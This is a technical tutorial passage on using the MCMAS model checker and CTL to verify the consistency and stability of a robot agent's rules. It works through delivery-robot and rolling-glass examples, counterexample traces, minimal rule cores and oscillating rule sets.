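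This is also a good reason to be careful with the puddle. The variables record what the robot believes, which can be wrong. If one sensor reports a dry floor and another a puddle, the robot may hold both *p* and *t* as true, and its rules then contradict each other when it has to choose a speed. Excluding a starting state is safe only if the robot's software can never hold that combination of values. If two separate sensors supply the values, it would be better to write a rule for when the sensors disagree.

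### False alarms from the default setting

The successor test can also report a conflict between rules that have nothing to do with each other. This happens if the programmer forgets to select SingleAssignment and MCMAS executes only one evolution line per step. Take these two lines, in a state where *p* and *c* are true and *d* is false:

```
c=False if p=true;
d=True if p=true;
```

If both lines take effect together, the only successor has *c* false and *d* true. Under the default setting there are two successors. MCMAS has executed only the first line in one, so *c* is false, and only the second line in the other, so *c* is still true. The state therefore satisfies `EX c_true ∧ EX c_false`, and the test reports a conflict over *c* although no rule sets *c* to true. It reports one over *d* for the same reason.

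This mistake does not occur in the guard test, because D for *c* is empty when no rule sets *c* to true. But the guard test still searches the reachable states, which the setting also affects, so the programmer needs the right setting for both tests.

The successor test could also miss conflicts, because it works only if MCMAS creates both successors when two rules clash, and SAIL's manual does not guarantee this for SingleAssignment. If MCMAS kept only one successor, the guard test would still find the conflict because both guards are true at that state. In models with several agents, the agents' choices also make runs branch, which can cause more false alarms in the successor test. The guard test is safer for a programmer who has to write the formula by hand.

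A robot that applies one rule at a time is consistent under Qu and Veres's relaxed definition, because two rules never act at the same moment. The robot can still reach a state in which one enabled rule would set *x* to true and another would set it to false, and what it does next depends on which rule its software picks. A programmer can still use the guard test to find such states.

### How long the checks take

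Qu and Veres compared the CTL formulas with their direct algorithms on ten rule sets of increasing size. For consistency, the CTL formula is the successor test, and the direct algorithm is the guard test with one BDD per variable. They also timed two ways of checking stability, which means that the rules always end in a state they no longer change. All times are in seconds:

| Variables | BDD variables | Reachable states | Consistency, CTL | Consistency, direct | Stability, CTL | Stability, direct |
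|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 95 | 5.4 × 10¹¹ | 0.049 | < 0.001 | 1.884 | 0.001 |
| 96 | 127 | 2.3 × 10²¹ | 0.128 | < 0.001 | 4.773 | 0.002 |
| 128 | 159 | 1.0 × 10³¹ | 0.248 | < 0.001 | 9.073 | 0.003 |
| 160 | 191 | 4.3 × 10⁴⁰ | 0.31 | < 0.001 | 10.381 | 0.002 |
| 192 | 223 | 1.8 × 10⁵⁰ | 0.547 | < 0.001 | 19.766 | 0.003 |
| 224 | 255 | 7.9 × 10⁵⁹ | 0.867 | < 0.001 | 29.341 | 0.008 |
| 256 | 287 | 3.4 × 10⁶⁹ | 1.154 | < 0.001 | 38.216 | 0.01 |
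| 288 | 319 | 1.5 × 10⁷⁹ | 0.571 | < 0.001 | 19.169 | 0.066 |
| 320 | 351 | 6.3 × 10⁸⁸ | 0.849 | < 0.001 | 29.308 | 0.062 |
| 352 | 383 | 2.7 × 10⁹⁸ | 2.242 | < 0.001 | 73.112 | 0.022 |

For the largest rule set, the direct consistency check is more than 2,000 times as fast as checking the CTL formula, and the direct stability check is about 3,300 times as fast. Even the successor test takes only 2.242 seconds, but that would be too slow for a robot that has to react to a glass rolling towards the edge of a table.

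These figures come from an artificial and very regular rule set made up of chains of 32 variables. Each variable passes its value to the next by the rules `a0 → a1`, `¬a0 → ¬a1`, `a1 → a2`, `¬a1 → ¬a2` and so on. The last variable passes the opposite of its value back to the first by the rules `a31 → ¬a0` and `¬a31 → a0`. In one chain, only *a0* is known at the start. Qu and Veres then added one to ten further chains in which every variable is known.

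In such a chain, the two rules that set a variable to opposite values always have opposite guards, because one needs the preceding variable to be true and the other needs it to be false. D is therefore empty for every variable, and the direct check finishes without examining any reachable states. The time below a millisecond covers only building the BDDs and finding them empty. The experiment does not measure the kind of search that the delivery robot's rules require, where the guards overlap and only a check of the reachable states can show whether the rules contradict each other. That search needs just one more operation per variable, an "and" of two graphs, so it may well be fast too.

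The table also omits the time MCMAS needs to build the set of reachable states. Both CTL formulas depend on this set, and so does the direct consistency check whenever D is not empty for some variable. For a robot that runs the check while acting, the relevant delay is the total time from reading the rules to the verdict.

The task is easier than the number of states suggests. In the added chains, every combination of values is a permitted starting state, and applying the rules once to all of these combinations gives all of them again. These variables can therefore have any values at every stage of the search, so the BDD for the reachable states does not need to test them. Only the chain that starts with unknown values restricts the set. It has 126 reachable states: 62 in which some variables are still unknown, and 64 in a loop that the chain then never leaves. For the largest rule set, this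 gives 126 × 2³²⁰ reachable states, or 2.7 × 10⁹⁸. The BDD for the reachable states is the same in all ten rows of the table, apart from the order of its variables.

Rules for a real robot would rarely be so regular. The experiment shows that a huge number of states is not in itself an obstacle, but it gives little idea of how long a check takes when hundreds of variables depend on one another in different ways.

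### Why the order of the variables matters

In the table, both CTL checks took about half as long with 288 variables as with 256. Qu and Veres do not explain this, but a likely reason is that MCMAS happened to find a better order for its BDD variables.

A BDD tests its variables in a fixed order. At each point in that order, it needs separate nodes for combinations of earlier values that affect the result differently. If related variables are far apart in the order, the BDD needs separate nodes for many combinations at the points between them, which makes the graph wide.

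The effect is easy to calculate for a formula that every model of this kind needs. A step of the model connects the present value of each variable with its next value, and the two must be equal for any variable that no rule changes. Suppose there are ten such variables. If the BDD tests the present and next value of the first variable, then those of the second, and so on, it only has to distinguish after each pair whether all pairs so far were equal. This takes three test points per variable, or 30 in total. If the BDD tests all ten present values first, it needs a separate branch for each of their 1,024 combinations, because it has not yet compared any of them with the next values. This takes 3,069 test points. With 32 variables, the first order takes 96 test points and the second about 12.9 billion.

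Model checkers therefore usually keep the present and next value of a variable side by side in the order. But rules also connect different variables. A guard that mentions ten variables works best if those ten are close together, while another may work best if some of them are close to other variables. A good order is a compromise, and programs look for one by trial and error and rules of thumb.

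The method dates from 1986, when Bryant's *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* presented algorithms that combine graphs representing Boolean functions in time proportional to the graphs' sizes. The algorithms are quick as long as the graphs remain small. In the worst case, as Bryant acknowledged, the size of a graph grows exponentially with the number of variables, which slows every operation on it.

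The lecture slides *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams* credit Bryant with a 1991 proof that the middle bit of a product needs an exponentially large graph under every variable order. They give a size of 40,563,945 nodes for multiplying two 16-bit numbers, and a growth factor of 2.86 for each further bit. At that rate, multiplying 20-bit numbers would need about 2.7 billion nodes. If the same factor holds for smaller numbers, multiplying 10-bit numbers needs about 74,000, which is within the 100,000 nodes that the slides describe as practical.

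This can matter for an agent's rules because ISPL allows arithmetic on whole numbers within a fixed range. A vehicle might have a guard that multiplies its speed by its reaction time and compares the result with the distance to the car ahead. Such a guard should be manageable with coarse measurements, but fine ones could make the check impossible. The programmer can avoid the multiplication by having other software do the calculation and supply the rules with a Boolean variable such as *too_close*. The model then no longer connects *too_close* with the speed, so it may include starting states in which the vehicle is standing still and yet too close to stop in time. The programmer has to exclude these by hand, as carefully as the state in which a dry floor has a puddle.

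MCMAS has several options for controlling the order of its BDD variables. According to SAIL's manual, `-o` selects one of four initial orders, `-g` determines which variables stay together when MCMAS rearranges them, and `-d` determines when it stops rearranging them, which by default is once it has computed the reachable states. The option `-u` prints statistics about the BDDs, even if the user interrupts the run. Changing the order affects time and memory but not the verdict, so when a check is slow it makes sense to try the other orders before simplifying the rules.

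## Reading the counterexample to find the rules at fault

When a check finds a conflict, the counterexample shows the programmer how the agent reaches the contradictory state. It is less helpful for deciding which rule to change, because both clashing rules may be correct and the mistake may lie earlier in the run.

### Building a shortest trace

Qu and Veres look for the shortest run, or trace, that leads to the conflict, because it is usually the easiest to understand. They build it from the search for reachable states that MCMAS already carries out. At each step of this search, MCMAS adds the new states it finds to the set of reachable states. Qu and Veres also store each step's new states separately, as a layer. Layer 0 contains the starting states, and layer *i* contains the states that the rules can reach in *i* steps but no fewer.

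To find a trace for two clashing rules with the guards g₁ and g₂, the checker does the following:

1. It goes through the layers in order until it finds the first one, layer *k*, with a state that satisfies `g₁ ∧ g₂`.
2. It picks one such state, then one of its predecessors in layer *k* − 1, then a predecessor of that state in layer *k* − 2, and so on until it arrives at a starting state.

A suitable predecessor always exists, because the checker puts a state in layer *k* only after reaching it from layer *k* − 1. The trace has *k* steps, and no shorter one exists, because the checker would have stopped at an earlier layer.

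The delivery robot from the previous section has the rules `p → q`, `¬p → r`, `q → x`, `r → ¬x` and `t → r`, where *p* means a dry floor, *t* a tray, *q* permission to hurry, *r* a need for care and *x* driving fast. Its thirteen reachable states form three layers of four, four and five states. No state in layer 0 has both *q* and *r* true, but one state in layer 1 does, so the trace has a single step:

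| State | p | t | q | r | x | Enabled rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | unknown | unknown | unknown | `p → q`, `t → r` |
| 1 | true | true | true | true | unknown | all except `¬p → r` |

Many traces may be equally short, and the checker picks the last state and each predecessor arbitrarily. Suppose the model also contains ten known variables that have nothing to do with speed, such as whether a door is open. The model then has 1,024 shortest traces, one for each combination of their values. MCMAS might show one in which the door is open, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the door matters.

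A programmer who suspects that *p* and *t* are the cause can temporarily exclude starting states in which both are true. This removes all 1,024 traces. If the check still finds a conflict, the new trace shows another way a conflict can arise.

Storing the layers takes extra memory because each needs its own decision diagram. Qu and Veres do not report how much memory this adds or how long it takes to extract a trace.

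### What MCMAS prints

The manual for MCMAS 1.2.2 from SAIL describes no separate command for this construction. Users get traces by checking an ordinary formula with the option `-c`, and the manual does not guarantee that these are the shortest. With `-c 1`, MCMAS prints the trace as text. With `-c 2`, it writes two files for each formula that has a trace, for example `formula1.dot` and `formula1.info`. The `.dot` file contains a graph that the program Graphviz can draw, and the `.info` file describes the states in detail. The option `-c 3` produces both the text and the files, and `-p` sets the folder for the files.

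MCMAS produces a counterexample if a formula beginning with A ("on all paths") is false, and a witness if a formula beginning with E ("on some path") is true. The safest way to request a trace is therefore `AG (!clash_x)`, which means the same as the earlier `!(EF clash_x)` but begins with A. The formula `EF clash_x` is false for the delivery robot even though the clash is real, so it would give no witness unless the programmer restricted InitStates to the one starting state that leads to the clash.

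The trace lists the values of the variables but not the rules that changed them. MCMAS's graphical interface labels each arrow between states with the agents' actions. If the rule set is modelled as one agent with one action, every arrow has the same label, so the programmer has to evaluate the guards in the last state to see which rules clash. If twenty rules set a variable to true and thirty set it to false, there are fifty guards to evaluate. The programmer could instead write fifty formulas, each testing whether one rule is ever enabled at the same time as a rule that sets the variable to the opposite value.

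A trace can also show that the programmer forgot to select SingleAssignment. In that case, the delivery robot's *q* and *r* would become true in separate steps, even though both rules were enabled from the start.

Some counterexamples need more than one run. The successor test, `AG ¬(EX x_true ∧ EX x_false)`, fails because a reachable state has two different successors, so a complete counterexample is a small tree, with a run to that state and a branch to each successor. In *Visualising CTL Witnesses and Counterexamples*, Rensink (2026) works out the least evidence needed for each CTL operator. One run is enough to show that a clash can happen, but showing that it can't requires evidence that covers every run. A model checker can therefore display a conflict in a few lines but has no equally short proof that a rule set is consistent.

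Rensink treats witnesses and counterexamples as the same thing, because in CTL, if a formula is false, its negation is true. This holds for a single starting state, but with several, a formula and its negation can both be false in the model as a whole. For the delivery robot, both `EF clash_x` and `AG (!clash_x)` are false.

MCMAS can produce trees, but only in part for formulas that mix A and E:

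| Formula | Result | What MCMAS shows |
|---|---|---|
| `AF AG p` | false | a loop, and from each state in it a further path to a state where *p* is false |
| `AF EG p` | false | a loop in which `EG p` never holds, without the paths that show why |
| `EF AG p` | true | a path to a state where `AG p` holds, without showing what follows |
| `EF EG p` | true | a path into a loop in which *p* always holds |

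The manual does not cover the successor test, where the E parts are inside a negation. If MCMAS handles them as in the second row, its trace stops at the contradictory state and leaves out the two branches, but it is still enough to evaluate the guards. The programmer can also explore the branches by hand with the option `-s`, which lists the possible steps from a state and allows choosing one or going back.

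### The robot and the rolling object

The household robot of Qu and Veres shows that a trace can end with two rules that are both correct. In the difficult case, the robot believes both that an object is rolling across the table (*roll*) and that there is no real object (*virt_real*), and it can stop the object or do nothing. Its goals are that the object does not become useless, that its action is proper and that its sensing is proper. With shortened names, it has ten rules:

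- `roll ∧ ¬stop → fall` and `roll ∧ stop → ¬fall`
- `fall → break` and `¬fall → ¬break`
- `break → useless` and `¬break → ¬useless`
- `idle → ¬stop` and `stop → handle`
- `virt_real ∧ handle → wrong_in_sensing`
- `useless → wrong_in_action`

Qu and Veres report that stopping the object leads to a contradiction over *proper_sensing*. The printed rules can't produce this contradiction, because none of them links *wrong_in_sensing* to *proper_sensing*. None links *wrong_in_action* to *proper_action* either. The rules `wrong_in_sensing → ¬proper_sensing` and `wrong_in_action → ¬proper_action` would fill the gaps, and Qu and Veres presumably intended something like them.

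It is also unclear how the goals enter the model. If they are only starting values, breaking a goal is a reversal, which the relaxed version of consistency allows. The strict version would detect it, but would also rule out the rules that Qu and Veres later add to correct the robot's beliefs. One solution is to write each goal as a rule whose guard is always true, such as `true → proper_sensing`, so that a broken goal shows up as an ordinary conflict between two rules. In ISPL, the guard could be `roll=true or roll=false`.

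With these additions, and with both beliefs true at the start, the two actions lead to these changes:

| State | "Stop it" | "Do nothing" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | *stop* is true, *idle* is false | *idle* is true, *stop* is false |
| 1 | *fall* becomes false, *handle* becomes true | *fall* becomes true |
| 2 | *break* becomes false, *wrong_in_sensing* becomes true | *break* becomes true |
| Clash in state 2 | over *proper_sensing* | over *useless* |

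In this model, both stopping the object and doing nothing break a goal. If the robot does nothing, it predicts that the object will break and become useless, which contradicts the goal about *useless* before *proper_action* changes. Qu and Veres describe only stopping the object as an inconsistency, and say that *proper_action* becomes false when the robot does nothing.

The mistake in the first trace is in the starting state, where the robot believes two incompatible things. Qu and Veres add two rules for the extra sensors, `¬sensed_roll → ¬roll` and `¬virt_real_derived → ¬virt_real`, which are meant to correct this. Rewriting the rules at the end of the trace would not help, because a robot should try to sense correctly, and a sensing error does mean that it has not done so.

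If all the rules apply together, as their definition requires, the correction works for a real glass. The reading for a light effect is false, so *virt_real* becomes false in the same step that *handle* becomes true. The guard `virt_real ∧ handle` is therefore never true, so the robot can stop the glass without a clash.

It fails for a light effect. Suppose the robot considers doing nothing. In the starting state *roll* is still true, so the first step makes *roll* false and *fall* true at once. No rule withdraws the prediction afterwards, and the robot concludes that an object that doesn't exist will break. Stopping it also leads to a clash, so neither action remains. The problem disappears if the robot corrects its beliefs first and only then starts predicting:

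| *sensed_roll* | *virt_real_derived* | Actions without a clash, all rules together | Actions without a clash, beliefs corrected first |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | stop it | stop it |
| false | true | neither | do nothing |
| false | false | stop it | either |
| true | true | neither | neither |

Qu and Veres may have intended this order, since they describe a cycle in which the robot re-evaluates uncertain perceptions after a failed check. They conclude that the robot can decide correctly unless both readings are true, which holds for the last column. A trace helps find the timing error because it shows *fall* becoming true in the same step that *roll* becomes false.

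### When the mistake lies before the clash

The last state of the delivery robot's trace likewise shows that `q → x` and `r → ¬x` clash, but the mistake could be in `t → r` if some trays don't need care. If *t* stands for a puddle instead of a tray, the starting state may be impossible or one of the sensors may be wrong. The programmer may also have forgotten a rule, which wouldn't appear in any trace.

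One way to look further back is to compare the failing run with similar runs that don't fail. *What Went Wrong* (2003), by Groce and Visser, examines how to explain counterexamples, and Groce and other colleagues followed it with *Error Explanation with Distance Metrics* (2006). *Why does it fail?* (2026) describes a method of this kind for Alloy, a language for modelling software. A solver finds cases with and without the fault, and the differences between them show which parts of the model probably contribute to the fault.

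For the delivery robot, the failing run starts with a dry floor and a tray. Without the tray, `t → r` no longer fires at the start and there is no clash. With the tray but a wet floor, `p → q` doesn't fire and again there is no clash. The comparison therefore finds two earlier rules that may need changing, but it gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Opening or closing the door makes no difference to the clash. *Explaining Counterexamples Using Causality* (Beer and colleagues, 2012) approaches the same problem through causality.

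*Towards Efficient Verification of Parallel Applications with Mc SimGrid* (2025) proposes looking for the step that makes the bug inevitable. In a parallel program, where different processes can act next, this step may come well before the failure and can give a much shorter explanation. The method helps little with a single agent whose rules all apply together, because each state has only one successor until two rules clash, so the clash is already inevitable in the starting state. It is more useful when other agents can choose what to do.

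Some researchers think an ordinary trace is usually enough. *Modelling Shared-Space Coordination in mCRL2* (2026) gives the example of a load balancer that should send requests to different servers in turn but always sends them to the same one. The trace uses the same names as the original program, and two consecutive requests to one server make the error obvious. However, the faulty instruction in this example produces the visible error itself. In the robot case, the error appears two steps after a bad starting state, and the rules' names don't appear in the trace.

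*ModelWisdom* (2026) is less optimistic about traces. It reports that users of TLA+, a language for specifying systems, still find it hard to interpret counterexamples and trace them back to the specification. Its tool links each step to the code behind it and uses language models to explain parts of the state graph. Linking steps to code would also help with MCMAS. A compiler that generates ISPL from the rules could record each rule's guard and print the enabled rules next to every state.

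### Finding a minimal set of contradictory rules

Another approach is to remove the conditions that the contradiction doesn't need. A set of conditions that can't all be true is called an unsatisfiable core, and it is minimal if removing any one of them makes the rest satisfiable. *Model-Based Diagnosis with Multiple Observations* (2025) gives an example with five conditions, three of which already contradict each other: x₁ is true, x₃ is true, and x₁ and x₃ are not both true.

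The simplest way to find a minimal core is deletion filtering, which *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) uses. The program tries removing each condition in turn. If the rest is still contradictory, it leaves the condition out, and otherwise it puts it back. Applied to the delivery robot's five rules, with *p* and *t* given as true, it removes only `¬p → r`. The remaining four rules form two chains that lead to opposite conclusions:

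- `p → q` and `q → x`
- `t → r` and `r → ¬x`

The core contains the two earlier rules and the two that clash at the end, and omits the rule that doesn't contribute to the clash. The core is more useful than the last state of the trace alone, in which `p → q` and `t → r` are enabled but don't set *x*.

This example treats the rules as plain implications, which can be contradictory even if no run reaches a conflict. For instance, the rules `b → c`, `¬b → c`, `b → ¬c` and `¬b → ¬c` can't all hold as implications, but none fires while *b* is unknown.

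To avoid this, a programmer can use deletion filtering, with MCMAS as the test. The programmer removes a rule, runs the guard test again, and leaves the rule out if the clash is still reachable. With fifty rules, one pass takes fifty runs. For plain formulas one pass is enough, because removing a condition can't create a contradiction, but removing an agent's rule can. With the real glass, for example, the clash over *proper_sensing* returns if the programmer deletes `¬virt_real_derived → ¬virt_real`. A rule that seemed necessary early in the pass may therefore become unnecessary later, so the programmer repeats the procedure until no single rule can be removed. Even then, removing several rules at once might give a smaller set.

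*Conflict Extraction in Probabilistic Datalog Analyses* (2026) applies minimal cores to Datalog, a language in which rules derive new facts from old ones. It finds sets of derived facts that can't all be true together, but could be if any one of them were removed. This is similar to checking an agent's rules, but the cores consist of derived facts, so a programmer would still have to find the rules that produced them.

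### From a core to a repair

A minimal correction set is a set of rules whose removal ends the contradiction, with no unnecessary rule included. The delivery robot has one core, so removing any one of its four rules is enough. If there are several cores, a correction must include at least one rule from each. *Optimal Correction Sets for Provable Redress of Contestable Causal Discovery* (2026) gives an example in which one core contains only item 4 and another contains items 1, 2 and 3. Each minimal correction is therefore item 4 plus any one of items 1, 2 and 3. A programmer with a single trace sees only one conflict and might not notice that one change could resolve several.

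Fault diagnosis applies the same idea to machines, with broken parts in place of wrong rules. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) includes a two-gate circuit in which assuming that one particular gate is broken is enough to explain the observed values. Assuming that both are broken would also explain them, but that diagnosis is not minimal because the second assumption is unnecessary. Even a minimal diagnosis may include more broken parts than another minimal diagnosis.

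None of these methods shows which correction is right. *From Errors to Proofs* makes this point about language models that translate problems into formal conditions. A core shows the model where its translation contradicts itself, but not what the correct answer is.

It is also usually better to make a rule more specific than to remove one. For the delivery robot, `p → q` can be replaced with `p ∧ ¬t → q`, so that the robot may hurry on a dry floor only if it has no tray. This works because *p* and *t* always have known values. The more obvious change is to replace `q → x` with `q ∧ ¬r → x`, so that the robot drives fast only when it doesn't have to be careful. That also removes the conflict, but the robot then never drives fast. On a dry floor without a tray, no rule gives *r* a value, so *r* stays unknown and the new guard never becomes true.

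Both repairs pass the consistency check, so the programmer also has to test that the robot can still do what it should. The formula for this test is `dry_empty -> (EF x_true)`, where *dry_empty* means a dry floor and no tray. It is false for the first repair and true for the second.

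## Rule sets that never reach a settled answer

An agent applies its rules until no variable changes. Even if the rules don't conflict, their conclusions may keep reversing, so this process never ends. Qu and Veres call a rule set stable if applying it from any starting state eventually leads to a state that the rules no longer change (a resting state).

### The robot's circular rules

The household robot becomes unstable if the programmer adds two rules that look sensible: stop the object if it is going to end up useless, and otherwise don't. With the physics rules, this gives eight rules:

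- `roll ∧ ¬stop → fall` and `roll ∧ stop → ¬fall`
- `fall → break` and `¬fall → ¬break`
- `break → useless` and `¬break → ¬useless`
- `useless → stop` and `¬useless → ¬stop`

Suppose a real glass is rolling and the robot considers stopping it. Since *idle* is false, the rule `idle → ¬stop` does not apply.

| Step | stop | fall | break | useless | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | unknown | unknown | unknown | *fall* becomes false |
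| 1 | true | false | unknown | unknown | *break* becomes false |
| 2 | true | false | false | unknown | *useless* becomes false |
| 3 | true | false | false | false | *stop* becomes false |
| 4 | false | false | false | false | *fall* becomes true |
| 5 | false | true | false | false | *break* becomes true |
| 6 | false | true | true | false | *useless* becomes true |
| 7 | false | true | true | true | *stop* becomes true |
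| 8 | true | true | true | true | *fall* becomes false |
| 9 | true | false | true | true | *break* becomes false |
| 10 | true | false | false | true | *useless* becomes false, as in step 3 |

If the robot stops the glass, the glass will not fall, break or become useless, so the robot need not stop it. But then the glass will fall, break and become useless, so the robot has to stop it. The guard test detects no problem because the two rules for each variable have opposite guards and are never enabled together.

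A programmer could limit the number of steps, but the answer would then depend on the limit. In this run, the robot stops the glass if the limit is 10 steps and lets it roll if the limit is 20.

Commercial rule engines have the same problem. *Infinite loops*, part of the software company Progress' documentation, warns that it is not always apparent when rules have entered such a loop, but that slower execution than expected is a good indication. The company's product includes a control that ends such loops. Red Hat's *Rule Attributes* describes a setting called `no-loop`, for a rule whose own effect would activate it again. This setting would not help the robot, because its rules reactivate one another rather than themselves.

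The fault lies in the rule `¬useless → ¬stop`, which makes the absence of damage a reason not to stop the glass, although there is no damage only because the robot stops it. If the programmer deletes this rule and *stop* starts as false, the robot predicts the damage, decides to stop the glass, withdraws its predictions one by one and settles with *stop* true and the other three variables false. The rule `¬roll → ¬stop` would be a safe replacement.

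### Why strict consistency guarantees stability

The strict version of consistency, which forbids a rule from reversing a settled value, would have rejected the circular rules at step 3. Qu and Veres prove that this version rejects every unstable rule set. A model has finitely many states, so a run that never settles must return to an earlier state. Between the two visits, some variable must change and then change back, which the strict version forbids.

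Strict consistency also limits how long the reasoning can take. A known variable never changes and an unknown one changes at most once, so a rule set with twenty unknown variables stops changing after at most twenty steps.

The proof also shows that if a run never settles, no assignment that agrees with its starting values satisfies all the rules when they are read as plain implications. For the rolling glass, the eight implications together mean that the robot stops it if and only if it doesn't stop it. So if a programmer finds an assignment that satisfies all the rules and agrees with a starting state, the run from that state will settle.

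The relaxed version allows a variable to change and then change back, so the proof no longer works. The circular rules never settle even though they never produce a conflict, so the programmer has to check stability separately.

Example 2 of Qu and Veres shows why they don't simply forbid reversals. It has six lines, with *a* known and *b*, *c* and *d* unknown:

1. `a → b ∧ d`
2. `b ∧ d → ¬c ∧ ¬a`
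3. `¬c ∧ d → ¬b`
4. `¬b ∧ d → c`
5. `c ∧ d → b`
6. `b ∧ c → ¬d`

In the table, each state gives the values of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* in that order, with 1 for true, 0 for false and ? for unknown.

| State | Changes |
|---|---|
| 1??? | line 1 makes *b* and *d* true |
| 11?1 | line 2 makes *c* and *a* false |
| 0101 | line 3 makes *b* false |
| 0001 | line 4 makes *c* true |
| 0011 | line 5 makes *b* true |
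| 0111 | line 2 makes *c* false, line 6 makes *d* false |
| 0100 | none, since no guard is true |

The rules reverse a settled value six times before the values stop changing, and no two rules ever conflict. If *a* starts as false, no guard is true, so the run stays in 0???. The rule set is therefore stable, and consistent in the relaxed sense.

### Checking for stability

In CTL, a variable *b* has settled in a state if `AG b_true ∨ AG b_false ∨ AG b_unknown` is true there, meaning that *b* keeps one value from then on. The stability formula joins these conditions for all variables and puts AF in front:

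`AF ((AG a_true ∨ AG a_false) ∧ (AG b_true ∨ AG b_false ∨ AG b_unknown) ∧ …)`

The formula takes a lot of computation to check because every AG needs its own fixed point, which the checker finds by repeating an operation on a set of states until the set no longer changes. An unknown variable adds three AGs and a known one adds two. This gives 11 AGs for Example 2 and 735 for the largest rule set in the speed test, which has 352 variables. AF requires one more fixed point.

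Qu and Veres replace the formula with three steps:

1. Find the states whose only successor is the state itself.
2. Find every state that can reach one of these.
3. Check whether all starting states are among those found in step 2.

For Example 2, step 1 finds 0??? and 0100. Step 2 finds all eight reachable states, including both starting states, so the rule set is stable. For the circular rules with *idle* false, step 1 finds only the two states in which nothing is rolling. No state with a rolling glass can reach them, so step 3 fails.

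Only step 2 needs a fixed-point computation, the usual backward search for EF. For step 1, MCMAS intersects the decision diagram of all possible transitions with the diagram of transitions that leave every variable unchanged. For step 3, it subtracts one set from another and checks whether anything remains. This is why the direct check was much faster in the speed test.

The saving depends on consistency. Step 2 establishes that a state *can* reach a resting state, whereas stability requires that it *must*. In a consistent rule set every state has exactly one successor, so there is no difference. A conflict makes the run branch, and one branch may come to rest while the other never does. Consider these rules, where *alarm* and *lamp* are known and *siren* is unknown:

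- `alarm → siren` and `alarm → ¬siren`
- `alarm → ¬alarm`
- `siren ∧ lamp → ¬lamp` and `siren ∧ ¬lamp → lamp`

If *alarm* starts as true, the first two rules conflict. Nothing more happens if *siren* becomes false, but the lamp goes on and off forever if it becomes true. Every starting state can still reach a resting state, so the rules would wrongly pass the three-step stability check. Qu and Veres therefore look for conflicts while they build the set of reachable states, and check stability only if they find none.

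If the check fails, the programmer needs to see the loop. In a consistent rule set, two loops can't share a state, because that state would need two successors. Qu and Veres discard all states that can reach a resting state, search the rest for loops, and use the stored layers of the state search to find a shortest run into each loop. To find just one loop, it is easier to take a starting state that failed step 3 and follow its only run until a state repeats.

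### When only one rule fires at a time

A robot that applies only one enabled rule at a time usually picks it at random, according to Qu and Veres. A line with two assignments then counts as two rules. Example 2 is no longer stable under this scheme, because a run can enter this loop:

`0101 → 0001 → 0011 → 0111 → 0101`

In state 0111, line 2 would make *c* false and line 6 would make *d* false. If both lines act at once, the run reaches a stable state. If only line 2 acts, *c* becomes false while *d* stays true, and the loop begins again.

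The loop continues only if the robot ignores line 6 every time it is enabled. Strong fairness excludes such runs by requiring that any rule enabled infinitely often also fires infinitely often. A weaker condition that covers only rules that stay enabled continuously would not exclude them, because line 6 is enabled in just one of the four states.

Strong fairness is a reasonable assumption for a robot that picks rules at random. If every enabled rule is equally likely, the robot has an even chance of leaving the loop on each pass, and a one in 1,024 chance of still being in it after ten passes.

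Strong fairness makes Example 2 stable again, but the run now ends in 0110, where *c* is true, instead of 0100, where *c* is false. Both are resting states under either scheme. Firing one rule at a time can never lead to 0100, because *d* becomes false only while *c* is true, and no rule can change *c* afterwards. A programmer who checks the rules as if they all applied together would therefore correctly predict that the robot settles, but get the wrong final value for *c*.

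Qu and Veres say that a single fairness constraint is enough for Example 2: if *b* and *c* are both true infinitely often, *d* must be false infinitely often. That leaves out a loop in which the robot never fires `b ∧ d → ¬a`:

`1101 → 1001 → 1011 → 1111 → 1110 → 1111 → 1101`

Here *d* does become false on every pass, but line 1 makes it true again because *a* is still true. The programmer needs a second constraint, for the rule that makes *a* false.

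### A loop that fairness cannot remove

In Example 3, *a* is known and *b*, *c*, *d* and *e* are unknown:

1. `a → b ∧ d ∧ e`
2. `b ∧ d → c ∧ ¬a`
3. `c ∧ d → ¬b`
4. `¬b ∧ d → ¬c`
5. `¬c ∧ d → b`
6. `b ∧ c ∧ e → ¬d`
7. `¬b ∧ ¬c → ¬e`

If all enabled rules apply together and *a* starts as true, the run settles in three steps: `1???? → 11?11 → 01111 → 00101`. If one rule fires at a time, it can instead go from 01111 to 00111, 00011 and 00010, and then round this loop:

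`00010 → 01010 → 01110 → 00110 → 00010`

Only line 6 could end the loop by making *d* false, but its guard requires *e* to be true. Line 7 has made *e* false, and line 1, the only line that could make it true again, requires *a*, which stays false. Line 6 is therefore never enabled in the loop, and strong fairness doesn't require it to fire. Even if rules are picked at random, with every enabled rule equally likely, a robot that has reached 01111 comes to rest with a probability of two thirds and otherwise loops forever.

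The connections between variables can give an early warning of such loops. They can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from each variable in a guard to the variable that the rule sets. An arrow is negative if making the first variable true tends to make the second false. Richard (2009), in *Negative circuits and sustained oscillations in asynchronous automata networks*, proved a conjecture about gene networks that also applies to rules. If variables change one at a time, a run can get trapped in endless changes only if some cycle of arrows has an odd number of negative ones. The theorem assumes that each variable has a single next value, so it suits rule sets in which opposing guards never overlap.

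The robot's circular rules have one negative arrow, from *stop* to *fall*. According to *Boolean automata isolated cycles and tangential double-cycles dynamics* (2022), a circle of *n* variables with an odd number of negative arrows has a single lasting loop of 2*n* states and no resting state. The robot has four variables, so its loop has eight states, as in the table. Only one variable changes at each step of the loop, so the robot follows it even if it fires one rule at a time, and fairness makes no difference.

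Trinh, Benhamou and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Boolean Network Theory of Datalog¬* that a program in Datalog with negation always has at least one set of conclusions that its rules support, provided it has no such odd circles.

Rules that apply together can loop forever even if the number of negative arrows is even. Suppose the programmer gives the robot with the tray two more rules, `¬left → right` and `¬right → left`, so that it always keeps one hand on the tray. When the rules apply together, its hands keep letting go and gripping again in unison, but when they apply one at a time, the robot still settles with one hand on the tray. *An open problem* (2024) describes the same effect in Boolean networks, where the resting states don't depend on the updating scheme but the loops do.

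### Software that applies rules in sequence

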